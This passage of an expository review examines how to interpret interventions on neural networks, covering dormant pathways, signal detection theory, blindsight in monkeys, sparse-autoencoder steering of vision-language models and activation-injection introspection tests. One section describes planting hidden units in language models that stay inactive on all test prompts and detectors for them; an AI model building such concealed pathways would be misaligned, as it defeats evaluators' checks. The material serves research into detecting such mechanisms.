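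If intervening on part of a layer has a larger effect than intervening on the whole layer, the result should raise suspicion. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer are disconnected, because the weights that follow ignore them. Without its disconnected part, the direction removed only 13.5% of the lead, and the disconnected part alone removed none. In the residual stream, the same search found a direction that removed 140.7% of the lead, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. That direction still removed 127.5% without its disconnected part.

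In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop that search method, agree that this geometry will be common but deny that it is an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part, and a test that penalises it for this is a bad one.

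They apply the test to h₃, the unit that does carry the signal. The part of h₃ that the output can read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying only that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

That result depends on the vector's length. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define copying for directions of length 1. At length 1, the readable part turns the output into 5 and the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but it eliminates the loss. The misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction. The test is therefore useless in the toy network, with or without rescaling, but it can separate good cases from bad ones in GPT-2's layer, which has hundreds of readable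 directions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The direction that removed 46.7% of the lead changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they treat as a failure to find anything. In their own work, such interventions often succeed around 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model usually share a signal, so a single part that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Both points seem reasonable. The experiment shows that a dormant pathway can have a substantial effect in a real model, but not that such pathways often change the model's answer.

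The underlying disagreement is about what an intervention is for. A dormant pathway is a real fact about a network, as Wu and colleagues say, if the question is what the network can be made to do. But it can't be part of what the network registers when shown a picture, because the network doesn't use it for any picture.

### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Neither side could check which successes were genuine, because nobody knows in advance what hidden pathways a trained network contains. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by planting their own in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds to one direction in the activations x of a later layer:

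activation = max(0, u·x − b)

Here u is the direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value that u·x reached on any test prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model behaves exactly as before. An intervention that pushes u·x past b switches the unit on. To label a successful intervention, Liu and Chen turned off the planted pathways and ran it again. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the planted pathways, which were the wrong mechanism.

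They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing between "is" and "are", and between "he" and "she". They then scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 50%.

The obvious way to detect a success that came through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the altered state is from natural states at the point of intervention. Two standard versions of this measure scored between 21% and 46% on the pronoun task, and neither exceeded 62% on any task. Interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism often produced states closer to natural ones than interventions that worked through the genuine mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking push change the answer, while the genuine mechanism may need a larger one. If so, keeping λ small is not enough to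 prevent successes through the wrong mechanism.

Their own detector first records the range of values that each unit later in the network takes on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding every later unit within its range, and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. In the example with two balls, z is always 0 on real faces, so the detector would hold it at 0. The first ball would lose its whole score for "face", and the second would lose nothing.

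This detector scored between 82% and 100% when the planted pathway pushed at least some units outside their normal range. It did much worse, scoring between 39% and 70% on the three larger models, when the pathway spread its effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Moving the later activity towards similar natural activity helped in most cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B the score was still no better than guessing.

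How the experimenter finds the direction also matters. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. The search selects for whatever produces the desired answer, and the planted route was often easier than the model's own. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. Taking a difference between averages, as in Topo-Omni, involves no search for the desired answer, so the resulting direction is less likely to depend on such a route.

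The results for models without planted pathways are also mildly reassuring. Among successful interventions that added a difference between averages, at most 0.2% relied heavily on later units outside their normal range, compared with at most 0.8% for the other standard methods. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the main directions of variation. About 30% of its successes on "is" and "are" looked suspicious. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed within its range, so pathways of that kind could be common without anyone noticing.

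These were all language tasks, and nobody has yet reported such a check for Topo-Omni, though it would be straightforward to run. The experimenter would record the range of every later unit's activity on real faces, then drive the face units during a video of a ball while holding the later units within those ranges. If the model stopped answering "face", the answer would have depended on activity that real faces don't produce. That would matter for the claim that the face units are sufficient for perceiving a face, though Liu and Chen note that it may not matter for a claim that some units are sufficient to control behaviour.

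## Whether a changed answer means changed perception

When an experimenter artificially activates a network's face units and the network answers "face" for a picture of a ball, the later layers may have received a false signal that a face is present. But the network may only need less evidence to answer "face". An experimenter can lower the evidence needed without touching the face units. Suppose the network answers "face" whenever a score is above zero, and the last layer computes the score by adding a fixed offset to the evidence from earlier layers. Raising the offset makes the network answer "face" for some pictures of balls. The earlier layers' activations stay the same, because the network runs in one direction and a change to the last layer can't affect the layers before it.

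Conversely, an intervention can change what a layer represents without changing any answer, if the later weights don't carry that change through to the output.

### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists have long had this problem with people, since someone who starts to report more faint flashes may be seeing better or may have become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities by measuring sensitivity and bias. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) describes the standard model, in which an observer receives a variable amount of evidence on each trial and says yes when it exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in standard deviations. Bias depends on where the observer puts the criterion. In a classifier, the evidence varies because the pictures differ, since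 the same picture always produces the same score.

Let H be the share of pictures with a face for which the network answers "face", and F the share of pictures without a face for which it gives the same answer. Sensitivity and bias are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 2 for 98%, about -1 for 16% and about -2 for 2%. A negative c means the network is biased towards answering "face", and a positive c means it is biased against that answer. The table shows results for an invented network tested on equal numbers of pictures with and without a face.

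| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | All pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Face units driven | 98% | 50% | about 2 | about −1 | 74% |
| Face units suppressed | 50% | 2% | about 2 | about +1 | 74% |
| Face information lost | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Suppressing the units lowers accuracy on faces from 84% to 50%, but it also lowers false "face" answers from 16% to 2%, so the network separates faces from other pictures as well as it did before. It only needs more evidence before it answers "face", and lowering its criterion would restore the original performance. An experimenter who tested only pictures of faces would probably conclude that the network had lost much of its ability to recognise them. In the last row, accuracy on faces is also 50%, but the network answers "face" just as often when there is no face, so no change of criterion could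 restore the original performance.

Driving units very strongly makes d′ hard to measure. If a driven network answers "face" for 99% of faces and 98% of other pictures, d′ is about 0.3. If it answered "face" for 99.9% of faces instead, d′ would be about 1.0, so a handful of pictures can change the estimate a lot. At 100% the formula gives infinity. When driven units make a model report a face for nearly every stimulus, as in Topo-Omni, we learn little about sensitivity, and we would learn more by driving the units less strongly.

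If the network has a score for "face", the experimenter can also apply every criterion to the scores and plot H against F. This plot, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, shows how well the scores separate the two kinds of picture without depending on any one criterion.

### An illusion can look like a bias

The signal detection measures d′ and c do not cleanly separate perception (d′) from the decision that comes afterwards (c), as Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. The observers judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The perceived length varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of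 1.2 cm, and the observers answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm.

In the diagrams that accompany the simulation, the tails shift the perceived length of both lines by about 0.8 cm. With outward tails, the short line looks 5.8 cm long on average and the long line 7.8 cm. Observers would answer "long" for 93% of long lines and 43% of short ones, so d′ is 1.67, the same as without tails, and c is −0.67 instead of 0. The illusion changes what the observers see, but only c changes.

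Suppose instead that the tails don't affect perceived length, and the observers only lower their criterion from 6 cm to 5.2 cm. They again answer "long" for 93% of long lines and 43% of short ones. The answers depend only on the distance between the criterion and the perceived lengths, so raising the perceived lengths has the same effect as lowering the criterion. When Witt and colleagues simulated a response bias in place of the illusion, they got similar values of d′ and c.

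This mistake has affected research on an illusion in which people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Researchers compared two beeps with silence, found that d′ was lower with the beeps, and concluded that the effect was perceptual. Witt and colleagues used the reported accuracies to compare two beeps with one, and found that d′ was nearly the same (0.73 and 0.83), while c, converted to the formula above, was −1.04 with two beeps and +0.62 with one. By the usual reasoning, the illusion would be perceptual when two beeps are compared with silence, but a matter of decision when they are compared with one beep.

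Driving units in a network creates the same ambiguity, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the later layers compute the "face" score as a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights w and an offset b. Adding λv to the activations gives

w·(h + λv) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·v)

The score rises by λ(w·v) for every picture, with or without a face, which necessarily changes c but leaves d′ the same. Raising the offset b by the same amount would produce exactly the same answers. Real networks aren't linear, so d′ will usually change somewhat, but an unchanged d′ is no evidence that the driven units affect only the decision.

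Witt and colleagues point out that the two explanations can be told apart when an effect shifts only one of the two distributions. If half the trials contain no signal, an illusion that alters only the signal will change d′. Ablation can do the same. Suppose a face unit is at zero on every picture without a face. Setting it to zero lowers the scores of faces and leaves the others alone, so H might fall from 84% to 50% while F stays at 16%. Sensitivity then falls from about 2 to about 1. Subtracting a fixed amount from the unit's activation on every picture could also bring H down to 50%, but with no loss of sensitivity. A fall in d′ shows that the score now separates faces from other pictures less well, but it doesn't show at which stage the network lost the evidence.

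Experiments with people can separate a sensory bias, which affects what they see, from a decisional bias, which is a preference for one response, by changing which response goes with which stimulus. The sensory bias should stay with the stimulus and the decisional bias with the response. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) used this method to study people's habitual biases in a simple two-alternative task. About half of the participants had only a sensory bias, about half had a mixture, and very few had only a decisional bias. On average, the sensory bias was about three times as large as the decisional bias.

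A comparable test would be to train a second output layer on the same intact network to answer another question about faces, such as how many there are. If driving the face units on a picture of a ball changed that answer from "none" to "one" as well as producing the label "face", the effect could not come only from the weights of a single label. Both output layers might still respond to abnormal activity in the same way, so agreement between them would be good evidence, but not proof, that the network perceived a face that wasn't there.

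### A signal that may not reach the output

An intervention that leaves the output alone is no easier to interpret. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for visual illusions inside denoising models, which learn to restore pictures from noisy copies and which many image generators rely on. They used 35 pictures in which two patches have the same colour but look different because of their surroundings. For each layer they measured

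Δ = average activation at the first patch − average activation at the second

Their main model was trained on photographs of churches. In its bottleneck, the middle of the network where the maps are smallest, Δ was fairly consistent across pictures. At the three layers they had chosen in advance, Δ was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as for the same patches on a plain white background. But Δ may not reflect only the illusion, because the boxes that marked the patches also contained some of their immediate background, and Δ did not fall when Ranka and Chopra rotated everything outside the boxes.

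They then picked the 140 channels of one bottleneck layer that best distinguished the two patches and set them to zero. This reduced Δ in a later bottleneck layer by 43.8%. Removing 500 random sets of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7% on average, and Ranka and Chopra give a "specificity ratio" of 8.3 for the comparison, but 43.8 / 4.7 is 9.3. Both the ratio of 8.3 and the test statistic they report for the same comparison would fit an effect of about 39%. The control analysis also lists 185 sensitive channels where the main analysis has 140, so the two may come from different runs. Even if corrected, the ratio wouldn't be very informative, because the middle 95% of the random sets' effects ranged from −21.4% to 28.2%, and dividing by an average so close to zero can make almost any effect look large.

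A more serious problem is that Ranka and Chopra chose the channels on the same 35 pictures they used to measure the damage. When they chose the channels on 34 pictures and tested the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%, and the signal fell in 32 of the 35 pictures. When they held out a fifth of the pictures at a time, the median was 8.7%. Both figures lie within the range of the random sets, although the comparison is rough because the random sets were tested on all the pictures together. The sensitive channels probably do contribute to the later signal, but 43.8% is likely an overestimate.

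To test whether the signal affects the restored picture, Ranka and Chopra copied activations from the illusion into the version without its misleading surroundings. They measured how far the brightness difference between the patches moved towards its value in the illusion picture, where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete transfer. At the bottleneck, the average for a single denoising step was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero. Three other models gave values between −0.0004 and 0.005. Ranka and Chopra call such representations "perceptual phantoms" because they are active inside the network but do not appear in its output.

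This null result is weaker than it seems, because the positive control failed too. They artificially increased the brightness signal at one of the patches by two standard deviations, which should have moved the pixels if the method could detect anything, but the median shift was 0.002. With one denoising step, the method evidently doesn't carry any injected difference through to the picture, so it can't show that the illusion signal in particular stays inside the model. A version with 20 steps also found no shift, but it had no positive control. The result is also less mysterious than its name suggests, because the two patches have the same colour and training rewards the model for restoring the picture as it was, so a good restoration should leave the illusion out.

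Ablation gives somewhat better evidence. When Ranka and Chopra removed the sensitive channels from the later bottleneck layer, the restored picture changed 9% to 14% less than when they removed random channels at the two noise levels they focused on. In the earlier layer, however, removing the sensitive channels changed the picture 18% to 21% more than removing random ones. These channels do affect the output, but it remains unclear whether they do so by carrying the illusion.

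### Information that a probe can read

Classifiers show a simpler version of the same mismatch. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared what a probe can read from a group of units with what happens when that group is removed, using AlexNet and three other ImageNet classifiers. For each class and layer, they divided the units into a grid of 16 equal-sized groups by overall activity and by selectivity, the difference between a unit's average activation for that class and for others. They trained a probe on each group to identify the class. They also set each group to zero and counted how many places the correct label fell in the network's ranking.

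The probes did best with units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. For most of these groups, removal had little effect. Most of the damage came from removing the group that was both highly selective for the class and highly active, especially in AlexNet and VGG16. For "bookcase", removing that group from one layer of AlexNet pushed the correct label down the network's ranking by nearly 300 places. In the other two networks, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, more of the groups mattered.

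Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes may often find directions that have little effect on performance. They are right that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts the effect of an ablation, but the ablations don't rule out that the network uses the information the probes detect. Each ablation left 15 of the layer's 16 groups in place, and several of those may have carried the same information as the ablated group. The ablations also disturbed the most active groups the most.

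Ablation can also miss the role of units that respond less to a class. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on most photographs and 0 on photographs of a junco, a small bird. A probe can use the zero to identify a junco, and the later layers might do the same. But setting the unit to zero on a photograph of a junco changes nothing, because it is already at zero. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class being tested, where such units are least active. To find out whether the network uses the low activation, an experimenter could raise the unit to 6 on photographs of juncos and see whether the score for the correct label falls.

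### Blindsight in monkeys

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to a light there when asked to guess. This condition is called blindsight. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (2013) gives its usual experimental definition as better-than-chance performance in forced-choice tasks without awareness. Experimenters typically measure awareness with a yes-or-no question about whether the person saw anything. Monkeys can't describe what they see, so testing them raises much the same problem as testing a classifier.

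In 1995 Cowey and Stoerig published the best-known experiment, on monkeys with damage to V1 on one side of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes its two tasks. In the first, a light flashed briefly in one of the four corners of a screen, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where it had appeared. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even when the light was on the side affected by the damage. In the second task, some trials had no light, and on those the monkey was supposed to touch a large outlined square. The monkeys also touched the square when a light appeared on the affected side. An experimenter who used only the second task would have concluded that the monkeys' brains had not registered the light.

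Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected that the monkeys might have been conscious of the lights in the first task and not in the second. The second task's more complicated rule may have taxed the monkeys' memory and narrowed their attention, so that they failed to notice lights on the affected side. Allen-Hermanson doubts this explanation, partly because such attention deficits usually follow damage to a different area, but agrees that the experiment didn't rule it out. The experiment didn't rule out bias either. A monkey that needs strong evidence before it reports a light will miss many lights in a yes-no task, but in a forced choice it has to pick a place even when the evidence is weak.

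Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, dealt with much of this by giving two monkeys both tasks in the same session with identical lights. In the forced-choice task, the monkey had to look towards one of two places. In the yes-no task, it had to look towards one of them if there was a light and keep its eyes still if there was none. If a monkey detects the light in a share p of trials and guesses in the rest, its forced-choice accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. Its expected success in the yes-no task is p, which equals twice that accuracy minus 1.

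| Light | Monkey | Forced choice correct | Expected in yes-no task | Observed in yes-no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, affected side | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Bright, affected side | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, normal side | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, normal side | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The monkeys detected far fewer lights on the affected side than their forced choices predicted. The prediction was about right for faint lights on the normal side, so the gap isn't a general feature of weak signals.

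To test for bias, Yoshida and Isa varied how often a light appeared, which changed how readily the monkeys moved their eyes, and traced an ROC curve for each task. Even after they corrected for the advantage of comparing two places in the forced choice, sensitivity on the affected side was significantly lower in the yes-no task. If anything, both monkeys leaned towards "yes" in that task, so reluctance to respond can't explain the misses. With the same damaged visual system, the monkeys therefore did well in the forced choice and much worse in the yes-no task, and the difference was in sensitivity as well as accuracy. The dissociation was incomplete, since sensitivity in the yes-no task remained above zero.

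Two inputs can affect a system differently even when it gives the same response to both. In *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (2012), monkeys with similar damage almost always classified lights on the affected side as blanks, but they took longer to do so than on trials that really were blank. Similarly, a classifier's scores can change while its top label stays the same.

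The monkeys' results show that a system can register a light, use it for one response and largely fail to use it for another. They don't show whether the monkeys experienced the lights. *Protocol for making an animal model of "blindsight" in macaque monkeys* (2022) acknowledges that researchers can assess this only indirectly. Even people's own reports don't always settle whether they experienced something. *Who's afraid of response bias?* notes that people who say they did not see something may mean only that it was faint compared with the other things they were shown.

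Allen-Hermanson proposes a way to get both responses from a single movement. The monkey would first learn to touch a green square if something had flashed and a red square if nothing had. Each square would have one region for an X and another for an O, and the monkey would learn to touch the region that matched the shape. If a monkey with damage to V1 touched the X region of the red square after an X appeared on its affected side, it would be identifying the shape while reporting that nothing had flashed.

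An experimenter could run a similar test on a network by training it with two outputs, one for whether a picture contains a face and the other for which side the face is on, and requiring both answers for every picture. After an ablation, the network might answer "no face" for most photographs of faces but still give the correct side. The ablation would then have removed the network's report of the face but left information about where the face was.

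## Asking a model that can answer in words

A network with two outputs can still give only the answers the experimenter has listed, whereas the patient with the electrodes could describe what he saw in his own words. The closest equivalent for an artificial network is to connect its vision part to a language model, intervene on the vision part, and ask what is in the picture.

### How a picture reaches the language model

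LLaVA, a widely studied vision-language model, has three parts. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. The encoder is a vision transformer that divides a picture 336 pixels wide into 24 × 24 = 576 patches and produces a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. A small network, the projector, converts these tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes its answer.

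An experimenter can change activations inside the encoder, at its output, or at the image-token positions inside the language model. A change inside the language model does not affect the encoder's activity, so it cannot show what the encoder's units represent.

Most of these experiments choose what to change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each token v from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

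v ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Each w is a fixed direction, b is a fixed offset, and each a measures how strongly its direction is present. Most of the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers call these directions features and usually name a feature after the pictures that activate it most. To steer feature k, they replace aₖ with a chosen value α, which shifts the rebuilt token by (α − aₖ)wₖ, and then pass that token on. The rebuilt token lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so a fair comparison needs an unsteered run that goes through the autoencoder too.

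### Pencils in a blank picture

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, inserted an autoencoder after LLaVA's encoder, gave the model a plain white image, and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature that responds to pencils, the poem took on the attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. The white image contained nothing the model could mistake for a pencil. But they didn't ask the model what was in the image, so the result may show only that steering made pencils a likely topic.

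In their other test, they prompted the model with "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." They set each of 1,000 features in turn to 100 at every image token, and used CLIP to score how well the model's word matched the 16 pictures that activate the feature most. For comparison, a photograph scores 0.283 on average with its correct label and 0.185 with a random one. Steering raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259 with the white image, and from 0.211 to 0.263 with 1,000 ordinary photographs and ten features.

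The improvement is about 48% of the range between the two reference scores (0.047 / 0.098). Pach and colleagues understate this share as about 22%, which is the gain relative to the unsteered score. The improvement is an average, so it doesn't show how many features worked. They also didn't score each word against the pictures for a different feature, so some of the gain on the white image could come from the model naming any object. This is less of a worry with the photographs, which already contained objects to name.

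They could also make objects disappear from the model's descriptions. The model correctly described a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries until they pushed the knife feature below zero. It then reported wooden utensils, and at more negative values it left out the knives but still mentioned the board and the strawberries. A classifier's score for "knife" would have shown only a decline, not the intermediate stage in which the model still reported some kind of utensil. The tokens may still have carried the shape of the knives, or the language model may have guessed what usually lies on a cutting board.

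Many features don't allow such a test. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how steering changes the probabilities that a smaller version of CLIP assigns to a list of about 5,000 words. Their steerability score sums the squared changes in probability. The score is about 1 if steering moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads it evenly over n words. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than about ten words. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features usually passed. In one layer, 1,322 of 12,000 did, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to a single word.

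A similar proportion of individual neurons were steerable, but there are far fewer neurons than features. In a sample of a quarter of one layer's neurons and features, the neurons gave access to about 50 of the words and the features to about 550. The features that were not steerable may still stand for something. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may work only in combination with others, that the list may lack the right word, or that steering may push the activations too far from their normal range.

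The last of these problems also affects the answers of a language model, which has learned to read only the tokens that real pictures produce. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose output consists of 55,296 mostly inactive features, and connected it to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 50,000 photographs, they set the features most closely tied to the correct label to zero, raised those tied to a random other label, and asked the model for the main subject. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the other one. When they raised many features strongly, however, the model increasingly produced abnormally long answers, which they treat as a sign of corruption, so they settled on moderate changes to one or two features. An off-distribution state is harder to notice when it happens to produce a fluent sentence instead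 of a rambling answer.

### Scoring captions blind

Free descriptions are harder to score than labels. A scorer who knows that the target was "knife" might count "wooden utensils" as a success, or as a failure if the aim was to remove the knife. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, dealt with this by hiding which caption came from which condition. They steered ten groups of related features, such as a group for tables, in the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B. They used the same request for every picture, asking the model to describe it in one short sentence, and the model always wrote its most probable answer.

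Zhao and colleagues generated four captions for each picture: one without steering, one with a random feature steered, one with the strongest feature of the group steered, and one with the whole group steered. They labelled the captions A to D in random order. A separate language model then received the picture and the captions and judged whether each caption expressed the concept. Four different models served as judges. For insertion, they set the features to three times their average activation on the ten pictures that best represented the group, and for suppression they used the negative of that value. The table gives the average success rates over 1,000 pictures in each test.

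| Condition | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.6% | 0% |
| One random feature | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Strongest feature in the group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The unsteered rate for insertion isn't zero, probably because some of the pictures already contained the object. One judge found the concept in 4.7% of the unsteered captions and another in 17.1%, but all four found it far more often after the team steered the right features.

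The random control steers only one feature, so the fair comparison is between 11.1% and 59.9%. This large difference rules out the idea that any steering of this kind makes the model mention the target. The 71.0% for the whole group has no such control, because nobody steered an equally large group of random features.

The suppression figures need more caution. Zhao and colleagues used only pictures whose unsteered caption mentioned the concept, so a change of wording could remove a mention but not add one to the count. Steering a random feature removed the concept from 12.4% of captions, which is the baseline for the other figures. Suppression also gave the features negative activations, which they never have on a real picture. As with the suppressed face units in Topo-Omni, the language model may have received a signal against the object instead of no signal about it.

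### Changing one part of the picture

Pach and colleagues steered every token at once, so their experiment cannot show whether the model assigns the added object to a place. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, changed only the tokens that covered one object. They trained a projector to produce image tokens that an autoencoder trained on text could rebuild, so that the direction for the word "dog" would also mean something in an image token. They then subtracted or added these directions in the first few layers of the language model.

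They tried this on 100 photographs with the language model Gemma-2-2B and three encoders. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, while DINOv2 and I-JEPA learned from pictures alone. A language model judged whether the object had disappeared from the description or been replaced by the new one, and whether the description contained invented details. The judging model had the original description, so the scoring was not blind.

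| Encoder | Most active token lies on the object | Removal: clean / with invented details / failed | Replacement: clean / with invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93% | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 8 / 25 / 67 | 17 / 47 / 36 |
| CLIP | 20% | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |

Kravets and colleagues explain the difference by how well each encoder keeps information at its original location in the image. In CLIP, the token that most strongly signals "cat" often lies somewhere other than on the cat, so changing the cat's patches misses that token. This probably explains part of the difference. With the larger Gemma-2-9B, CLIP's most active token lay on the object 64% of the time, and failed replacements fell from 89 to 62, but failed removals hardly changed, at 77. It is also possible to steer selected patches in CLIP. When the team adapted an earlier method that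 works inside CLIP's encoder, the method replaced the object in 65 of the 100 photographs, though 31 of those descriptions included invented details.

The removals show how much of an answer can come from the language model. In one photograph, a cat sat on a couch. After Kravets and colleagues subtracted "cat" from its patches, the model described a person on the couch in a white shirt and a red scarf. When they removed a bird from a branch, it described a fish hanging from the tree. Neither the photographs nor the interventions contained a person or a fish. The team thinks subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible. With DINOv2, about half of the successful removals produced invented details, so an experimenter can't assume that the altered state contains everything in the description. The patient's report of a cartoon character may have involved some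 filling in too, but he could at least answer follow-up questions about it.

Kravets and colleagues compared three ways of turning the cat into a dog to check that they had changed more than the model's choice of words. When they changed the image tokens, the model described a dog sitting on the couch with a pillow. When they made the same change to the text tokens, it described a dog playing in the grass with a cat beside it, or, without any image, a dog running in a park. Only the first answer fits the scene. They call this direct causal evidence that the method changes what the model perceives, but they report the comparison for only one photograph. The directions also come from text, so adding "dog" to an image token may be much like writing the word "dog" on that part of the picture. Since the change happens after the encoder has finished, it shows how the language model uses image tokens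 but provides no evidence about the encoder's own units.

An open description still narrows the possibilities more than a forced choice does. In another example, Kravets and colleagues added a direction for sadness to the patches covering a dog and asked whether the dog was happy. The answer changed from yes to no, but a general bias towards "no" would have had the same effect. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10. A bias towards the word "dog" wouldn't by itself produce a description that puts the dog on the couch and leaves out the cat.

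### Removing the tokens that cover a text

An experimenter can also remove part of the encoder's output and test what the model can still report. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, studied pictures whose coarse structure hides text that people can read by squinting. They trained the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B until it read 90.5% of the hidden strings in a set of artificial pictures. Because they had made the pictures, they knew which of the 1,024 image tokens covered the text.

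Peng and colleagues took the picture's tokens before they entered the language model and replaced those covering the text with the average of the others. This reduced accuracy to 87.0%. When they also replaced the tokens in a margin around the text, about 392 tokens in all, accuracy fell to 71.5%. Replacing the same number of random background tokens left accuracy at 91.0%. The model's reading therefore depends on tokens at and around the text, and replacing 392 tokens does no harm in itself.

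The control matches the number of tokens but not the size of the change. A background token is probably closer to the background average than a text token is, so replacing it changes less. A control that also matched the size of the change would be stricter. The random tokens are also scattered across the picture, whereas the text tokens form a connected area. The model could still read 71.5% of the strings after losing every token on or near the text. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so other tokens presumably carried some information about the text. Removing the tokens at one place therefore does not necessarily remove all the information the encoder took from there.

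The same work shows that a model's denial can be misleading. Before the extra training, the model returned an empty answer for 123 of 256 pictures that contained text. Yet on matched pairs of artificial pictures, a probe on the untrained model's encoder ranked the picture with hidden text above the one without it 96% to 98% of the time. It was much harder to decode which character the picture contained, with a best score of 72% for Chinese characters, where guessing gives 50%.

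The original model scored 26.5 out of 100 on a reading test. Further training of only the language side raised the score to 29.3, training only the vision side raised it to 71.1, and training both raised it to 88.6. The failure to read therefore came largely from the encoder, which had not made the characters clear enough. The encoder did carry the information that text was there, though, so "no text" was a poor description of its state.

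### Seen or only thought of

When a steered model writes "pencil", it may be treating the pencil as part of the picture, or steering may only have made the word more likely. Researchers have recently begun to ask models which it is, starting with text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added the direction for some concept on some trials. The models sometimes reported an injection and named the concept before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports.

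These tests combine a forced choice with an open question. In a prompt from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model is told that half the trials contain an injection, answers 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection, and then names the concept if it chose 2. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on Qwen and Llama models, which often reported an injection correctly but named the wrong concept. A model may therefore detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The models made no false reports in sets of 30 and 50 trials without an injection, although such small samples are compatible with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%. The researchers also asked questions that should get a "no", such as whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The models answered "yes" to these less often than they reported injections into themselves,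 but they showed signs of a bias towards "yes" at some layers.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies the method to pictures. Inside the language model, the researchers added a concept's direction either at the image tokens, to imitate something seen, or at the positions of the answer, to imitate a thought. The models often reported an injected concept as an object in the picture, or an association with a visible object as an injected thought. Gemma-3-27B cleanly identified 35% of injected concepts when the picture showed no object, but only 3% when it showed one. Injections through the visual pathway could lead models to describe the concept as part of the picture while reporting few or no injections.

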